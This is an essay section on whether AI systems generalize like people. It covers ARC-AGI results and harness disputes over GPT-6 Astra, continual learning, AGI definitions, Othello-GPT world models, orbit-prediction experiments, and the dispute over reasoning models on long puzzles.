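A high score did not require a large or general model either, so the score alone cannot distinguish a general learner from a narrow system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that solved about 76 percent of a public set of puzzles. Its designers built it around the puzzles' two-dimensional grids and trained it only on ARC data. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one processor. The network can do nothing except ARC puzzles, but it got nearly the same percentage as o3 did at the cheaper setting on different puzzles.

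A correct answer also doesn't prove that a system has learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that solve the original puzzles can reuse the rule they inferred in closely related ones.

### ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, and renamed the original set ARC-AGI-1. To confirm that people could solve the new puzzles, the foundation tested more than 400 people in San Diego. According to AI Engineer, each puzzle was solved by some of them, though not necessarily by all. Among the first models tested, Claude 3.7 scored 0 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 percent, according to eWeek.

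The foundation's 2025 contest limited each entry to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part and that the best entry scored 24 percent. The most successful new technique was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, tests it, and uses the result to improve it. The system can test a solution against the puzzle's own examples, because any rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. However, a wrong rule may also fit all of them.

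Commercial models had fewer limits on spending. In late 2025, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle, and a refinement system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 percent at $30. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85 percent. These general models did much better on the new, harder puzzles than Cognizant's small specialized network, whose score fell from 76 percent on the old puzzles to about 17 percent on the new ones.

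### Games without instructions

In both sets of puzzles, the solver knows the task and has all the necessary information from the start. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games, each with several levels and no instructions. A player has to explore to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize divides the human baseline for a level by the machine's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Using fewer than 10 earns nothing extra. Only actions that change the game count, so the machine can compute for any length of time between them.

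ARC Prize (2026) announced the test with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The first figure means that people solved every game, not that a typical person scores 100%. At launch, the baseline for each game was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI later used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A player who finished every level but took 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score.

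The machines' scores were very low. ARC Prize planned to stop each machine once it had taken five times as many actions as a human. Under that limit, a machine that finished every level would score at least 4 percent, so a score below 1 percent means it finished very few levels.

An experiment at Duke University showed that designers could easily raise a model's score on this test, too, by supplying the skill themselves. With a harness that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize therefore excluded such harnesses from its official results. In the foundation's 2026 contest for free, openly published programs, Tufa Labs won the first interim prize and found that handmade tools hurt its model's performance. According to ARC Prize, the model did better when it was allowed to improvise, as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"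 would suggest.

### OpenAI's objection to the harness

By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because the model had solved open mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an explanation they found in the harness.

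The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The record kept the model's moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or discoveries behind them, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI's engineers changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning and summarized its oldest material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, still below the estimated 48 percent for the average tester. Sol also wrote a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to repeat its earlier reasoning.

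OpenAI concluded that much of Sol's apparent confusion came from the harness. Unlike the Duke harness, neither setting contains information about the games, so the improvement did not come from OpenAI giving Sol knowledge of the task.

### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

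| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of test | Provider Adapter | Cost of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

Memory made a much larger difference than reasoning effort. At maximum effort, switching to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. By contrast, o3's higher scores had required far more compute.

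ARC Prize considers the Standard harness fair because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI considers its own settings fair because it trained its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. People taking the test also remember their earlier thinking.

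The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies, or Astra with earlier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses. The proper comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

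The Provider Adapter figure is a fairer measure of what Astra can do, because a general system needs a working memory and the one used here is not specific to the games. The best of six results probably overstates Astra's ability slightly, but even the worst was 96.7 percent. However, outsiders cannot read the model's private reasoning, so they cannot check how it reached its answers.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't access the adapter, whereas The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Those features work with OpenAI's models, so a rival would need equivalents for its own. Such aids may also help other models. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from NVIDIA, but it doesn't say how closely the harness was tailored to the games.

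### The prediction that failed

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even a machine that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. The foundation acknowledged that it had been wrong and that Astra had surpassed people by this measure.

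It still finds that programs relying on brute force need many more actions. Leading models, by contrast, usually play about as efficiently as people once they work out how a game functions. Astra's notes show that it did this by recording the rules and positions in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of planned changes.

In a separate experiment, Astra was allowed to run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols. Some of these tools used search. In 2020 Wind had to write the operations that his program searched through, but Astra could write its own for a game it had never seen.

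Astra's result is some of the best evidence for the continuum view, which predicts that machines will need less and less experience until they need only as much as people do. But the count covers only experience within the game, and Astra had also read far more text than any person. ARC Prize had shown an early version of the test in mid-2025 and published 25 games, so a company could have made thousands of similar ones for practice. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but not from practising on similar games. The foundation's post does not discuss what Astra trained on. Under Chollet's formula, any such practice would count against Astra, though people also come to the test having played other games.

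The human comparison may also favor Astra. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. This gave them a reason to finish quickly, but not to limit their actions. A person can press a button in a second to see what it does, while a model can instead reason at length, which doesn't count toward the score. The median is also an easier standard than the one ARC Prize used at launch, which was the second-best of ten players.

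People remain much cheaper. Human participants attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $13, plus any bonus. If the 110 unpublished games are divided equally between ARC Prize's two hidden sets, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The foundation puts the human cost at less than a tenth of a cent when it counts only the brain's energy use, priced as electricity.

### The claim that AGI had arrived

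At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but declined to call it AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organization with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had reached AGI. The games have fixed rules, clear goals and no element of chance, unlike most of what people have to learn. Astra learned one family of skills efficiently, but Brockman's claim requires evidence about many others.

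Results on other tests were mixed. According to The Next Web, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its index of general ability, the same as Sol. Astra did better at long office tasks but worse at banking support, scientific programming and working with long documents. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general ability well, an eightfold improvement on it should have come with better results on the other tests too. In 2019 Chollet acknowledged, as one of ARC's weaknesses, that nobody had shown whether its scores predict performance on anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

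However, Chollet had said before Astra appeared that any rapid improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress toward AGI. He made the statement soon after the test's launch, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score on the Standard harness then rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in less than six months. A critic who now says that the games never required general learning should explain why this was not apparent in March.

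Machines have also taken less time to score above 75 percent on each new version of the test. The first version took five years and the second about one. Astra passed that mark on the third in under six months with the Provider Adapter, though not with the Standard harness. Companies were also spending more on AI and giving the tests more attention, so the shorter times do not measure progress in learning alone. Five AI companies help pay for ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, which has an outside academic panel audit its scoring.

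The foundation keeps looking for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. TBPN Digest's *arc prize launches arc agi v3* (2026) reports that, by this approach, AGI will have arrived when no such gaps remain. One weakness is that someone looking for gaps may find small ones long after they stop mattering. A machine's failure on a new version is also partly a result of how the designers chose the tasks.

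By March 2026, ARC Prize had begun work on a fourth version and was planning a fifth. The fourth version does not appear to have come out by early December, and no verified score has replaced Astra's. In September the foundation said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Innovation will be harder to score than a video game, because there is no list of correct answers and no count of the actions a human needs.

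## How the models still differ from people, 2017 to 2026

GPT-6 Astra finished unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person, but it had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Defenders of the difference view have long cited the amount of experience machines need as evidence that machines learn differently from people, and in 2016 the usual example was a video game.

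### How much experience learning takes

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares people with DQN, DeepMind's learning program for Atari games, on Frostbite, a 1983 game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN practiced for the equivalent of 924 hours and reached less than 10 percent of the score of a professional gamer who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions of the program reached 83 and 96 percent, but one of them had reached only 46 percent after 231 hours and was barely better than random play after two. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

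Someone who knows Frostbite can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or catching as many fish as possible, while DQN would need retraining.

These figures are out of date. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human score on more than half of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, though it still scored far below people at Frostbite. Language models can also take on a new goal stated in a sentence, but they are first trained on far more text than a person reads.

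A child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the child encounters.

The BabyLM contest limits each entry's training text to 10 million or 100 million words. In the first contest, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many of these tests concern grammar, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural. The rules did not limit how many times a model could train on the same text. Most attempts to present easy text first, as parents do, did not help. The contest showed that a network can learn a good deal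 of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it did not produce a model with a 13-year-old's knowledge or ability to reason.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with the words spoken nearby. For 22 common words, the network picked the matching picture out of four about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some word meanings can therefore be learned from a small part of one child's experience without any built-in knowledge of language.

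### The head start from evolution

A reviewer of the Frostbite article objected that DQN started from scratch, while people came to the game after years of solving related problems. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. People never start from scratch, they argued, so a machine also needs rich prior knowledge to learn like a person, whether built in or learned.

Some of a child's prior knowledge comes from evolution. From about two months, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. If evolution counts as training, a language model's pretraining may be the counterpart of that inheritance, and the fair comparison begins after it. Measured that way, Astra performed at or above the human level on new games.

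The size of the genome limits this reply. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold about 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes. Evolution cannot have passed on nearly as much detailed knowledge as a model gets from text. But it could have passed on a very good way of learning, and the size of the genome does not show how much trial and error it took to find one.

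Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that people have a better learning method than models do, since they learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples. Evolution may explain why people see and walk so well, he argued, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. The argument is good but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on abilities that evolved earlier, such as judging quantities and finding one's way.

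If the difference view was right, machines would keep needing far more experience than people even as their scores rose. This prediction has held for total experience, but on at least one family of games it has failed for the experience a machine needs with a new task after training.

### Learning after training ends

Companies normally freeze a language model's weights when they release it. A conversation changes the model's context, which is the text it can currently take into account, but not its weights.

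Neural networks tend to forget old material when they train on new material, a problem that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Suppose a tiny network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 4 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 2 and 2. It now has to learn to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on this example alone changes the first weight to 3, so the network now outputs 5 for the old example. Weights of 3 and 1 would fit both examples, but the network could find them only by training on both together. To avoid forgetting, a large model would have to keep training on a sample of everything it has learned.

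Companies also have practical reasons not to update a model's weights as people use it. Millions of people share one set of weights, so learning from customers could expose their private information or let a malicious user spoil the model for everyone. Separate weights for each customer would cost more to store and run. A company that tests a model before release would also have to retest it after each change.

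A model begins each job with the same network, so developers use notes as a substitute for learning from earlier jobs. A model can save a note that a client wants prices in euros, and software can put that note into its context the next day. This works well for facts and instructions, and good notes made a large difference in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the model must find the right note each time, and notes from a thousand similar jobs do not turn into skill the way practice does for a person.

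Researchers have made some progress on changing a model's weights without erasing what it already knows. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, taught new facts to a model with a large bank of memory slots. They updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they retrained the whole network.

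In "Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning" (January 2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a way to teach a model new skills. One copy of the model gets a worked example in its context and acts as the teacher. A second copy makes its own attempt without the example, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the second copy learns from its own attempts, its weights change less than they would if it had to imitate someone else's text. A model trained this way learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones, while ordinary retraining on the same examples caused more forgetting.

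In these experiments, people chose what to teach and when to train, and the sequences were short. An employee, by contrast, learns for years from unlabeled experience and decides what is worth remembering. The nearest commercial example of this kind of learning is probably the code editor Cursor, whose developers said in September 2025 that they retrained its suggestion model several times a day, using records of which suggestions programmers accepted. But that model learns only one task, and all users share it.

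### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) highlights the models' inability to store new knowledge. It defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." The definition relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

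| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, which fits the continuum view's prediction that systems will do a wider range of things. Some of the gains in vision and hearing came from giving the newer model images and sound, so more compute was not the only cause. Memory storage did not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues describe using a very long context in place of stored memories as a workaround that can make a system look more general than it is.

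The total depends heavily on how one combines the ten scores. Averaging them would give 90 percent to a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storage, although it could never learn a new job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strong abilities hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root would avoid this, but it would give that system zero, the same as a system that could do nothing. A person with severe amnesia is badly disabled but still has intelligence, so neither rule seems right.

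The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the score leaves out six of the theory's sixteen abilities, all of them physical or sensory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities deliberately, to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensing and movement half the total weight, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition does not specify whether doing a task when prompted is enough.

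The ten categories describe how abilities vary among people, and machines' abilities may not divide in the same way. Musser points out that people can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas told him that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. A test that isolates one ability in a person may therefore measure several abilities at once in a model.

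The paper scored no model later than GPT-5, so its 57 percent should not be taken as a current figure.

### A board inside a network

Hendrycks's score measures what a system can do. The dispute is also about how the system does it, and whether a network trained on sequences learns anything about the world that produced them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Emergent World Representations* using Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules.

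Most of the games consisted of random legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) counts about 23.8 million of these synthetic games, compared with 132,588 championship games. After training, the network's top choice was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. The researchers also trained a version on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games that began with that move, so it could not have been relying on memorized games.

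They then trained a small separate program, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and it was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. A probe can find information that the network itself never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity to represent a board with one disc of a different color. The network's predictions switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network's way of representing the board was simpler than it had appeared. The network recorded each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

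Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the claim that predicting sequences can produce only surface patterns. But a network may use a board for predicting moves and ignore it when learning something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, retrained a network on 100 labeled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences that ended in the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71, although the first chose legal moves 99.9 percent of the time.

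A possible explanation is that the networks kept only the information their task required. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

Their study also contains evidence that much of what the network had learned about Othello transferred to a task it had not been trained to do. The networks had to identify which color had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without pretraining.

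### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned the force behind them.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the correct value for 1 percent of the positions in our solar system, but it predicted the force poorly for the rest.

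A larger test used a program that searches for short formulas to describe the network's answers. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*)), where *m* is one of the masses, which leaves out distance. The task was possible, because a simple program that received the true masses and positions recovered the right law every time.

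The researchers also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the remaining forces were poor. Newton's law of gravitation surely appeared many times in all three models' training data, so they either failed to recognize that it applied or failed to use it.

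In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the first failure to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu's team instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to help them recover from their own errors.

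They then varied how many past positions the network received. Two positions and the force are enough to calculate the next position. A planet that has moved from 10 to 12 would reach 14 if nothing pulled on it. If it reaches 13.5 instead, the force accounts for the missing 0.5. Networks given only two positions encoded the forces almost perfectly, while those given 100 encoded the forces less well but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

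Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's law, but people helped by choosing a restriction that suits Newtonian physics. Better prediction would not have led the network to that law, because the networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately. This matters for the argument that compressing data leads to understanding, because an ellipse is a good compression of an orbit, and a real law of nature, but can't predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which showed that the forces were present in the network, but they did not test whether it would use them on a new task.

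Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the orbit experiment with the leading models of 2026. A related test, *HalluWorld* (2026), measures how often models make false statements about a small grid world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5 was wrong 5 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.5's error rate ranged from 0.1 to 25.3 percent across parts of the test, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with extended reasoning than without it.

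### The dispute over long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models can follow a rule through a long problem. They distrusted mathematics tests, partly because people had done better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one while models had done worse, which suggested that the models had seen the older problems. They instead used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules.

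One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the whole stack, the player moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, then puts the rest back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

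The researchers ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither type solved any. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the correct procedure did not prevent the failure on larger puzzles.

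Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, but the researchers had still scored the models as failing it. He also argued that models cut long answers short, sometimes printing a note that this was to save space. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one. He admitted that he had run too few trials for firm conclusions.

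The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the larger puzzles, which have no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues also found failures with three pairs, which can be solved. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, so the limit of 64,000 cannot explain failures at that size. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi also appear in many textbooks, so writing one is poor evidence of reasoning.

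A small, constant chance of error on each move could explain the collapse better. The table shows the chance of completing the puzzle without an error if each move is independently right 99 or 99.9 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |

The model's success rate falls from 73 percent with five disks to 8 percent with eight, although it is equally accurate on every move. Giving it a procedure would not help much, because its problem would be carrying out the steps rather than finding them. In *BeyondBench* (2025), for example, a small model with 4 billion parameters made 22 correct moves on the seven-disk puzzle, broke the rules on the 23rd, and announced at move 63 that it had finished. Errors in carrying out the steps do not explain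 why the models write less on harder puzzles.

Later experiments support parts of both positions. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks when they had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answers was not the only cause. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time. They repeated each request until one answer was well ahead of the others, which worked because the model was usually right about each move.

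The failures are therefore real, but people can fix them with a suitable harness. They also have not been compared with human performance. Someone who had to write out 1,023 moves without seeing the pegs would probably make mistakes too, although most people would notice that a puzzle cannot be finished in half the necessary moves. No one appears to have published a repeat of all four puzzles on the leading models of 2026.

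### Whether learning from data is intractable

Iris van Rooij of Radboud University and five colleagues argued in "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024) that no practical procedure could learn human-like intelligence from data.

They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She wants a procedure that finds a program, no longer than some fixed size, whose behavior matches people's noticeably more often than chance. They suppose that such a procedure exists and always finishes in a reasonable time. Running it and checking the resulting program on new data would then show whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Deciding between those two cases is known to be at least as hard as a large class of problems that most computer scientists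 believe have no fast solution, so the engineer's procedure is almost certainly impossible.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied in November 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires the procedure to work for every possible pattern of behavior, including patterns with no structure a learner could use. Because nothing in the proof is specific to people, the same reasoning would show that no general procedure can learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Yet programs learn this easily because the photographs have structure.

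The number of examples needed to learn a task depends on the task's structure. With 60 yes-or-no features there are about 10^18 possible situations, and a trillion examples would cover about one in a million of them. Those examples would not help with the rest if the right response to each situation were random. But if the response depended on only one feature, a few dozen examples would almost certainly be enough to identify it.

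Van Rooij and colleagues may be right that human behavior is too complicated to learn, but showing this would take a separate proof based on the properties of human behavior. Their low standard for successful learning makes this harder to prove, because language models already predict human text far better than chance. Intractability results also describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, not whether a particular case can be solved. Checkers is provably intractable as the board grows, but Schaeffer's team solved it on the standard board.

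### What current skeptics would accept

Yann LeCun believes language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they learn from text and not from observing how the world works. He often contrasts them with a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world.

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks will not reason reliably until they are combined with explicit rules and symbols. He has been more precise than most about what would count against this view. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. He also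 co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which gives a second standard for judging AI.

Sutskever said in his 2025 interview that models generalize far worse than people and that scaling them up a hundredfold would not change this by itself. He expects new research to solve the problem but did not name a result that would persuade him existing methods were enough.

Joscha Bach wants a system that learns and reasons better than people after reading less. He told Musser that it should also be much more compact than people and should not need a lot of computing to answer even simple questions.
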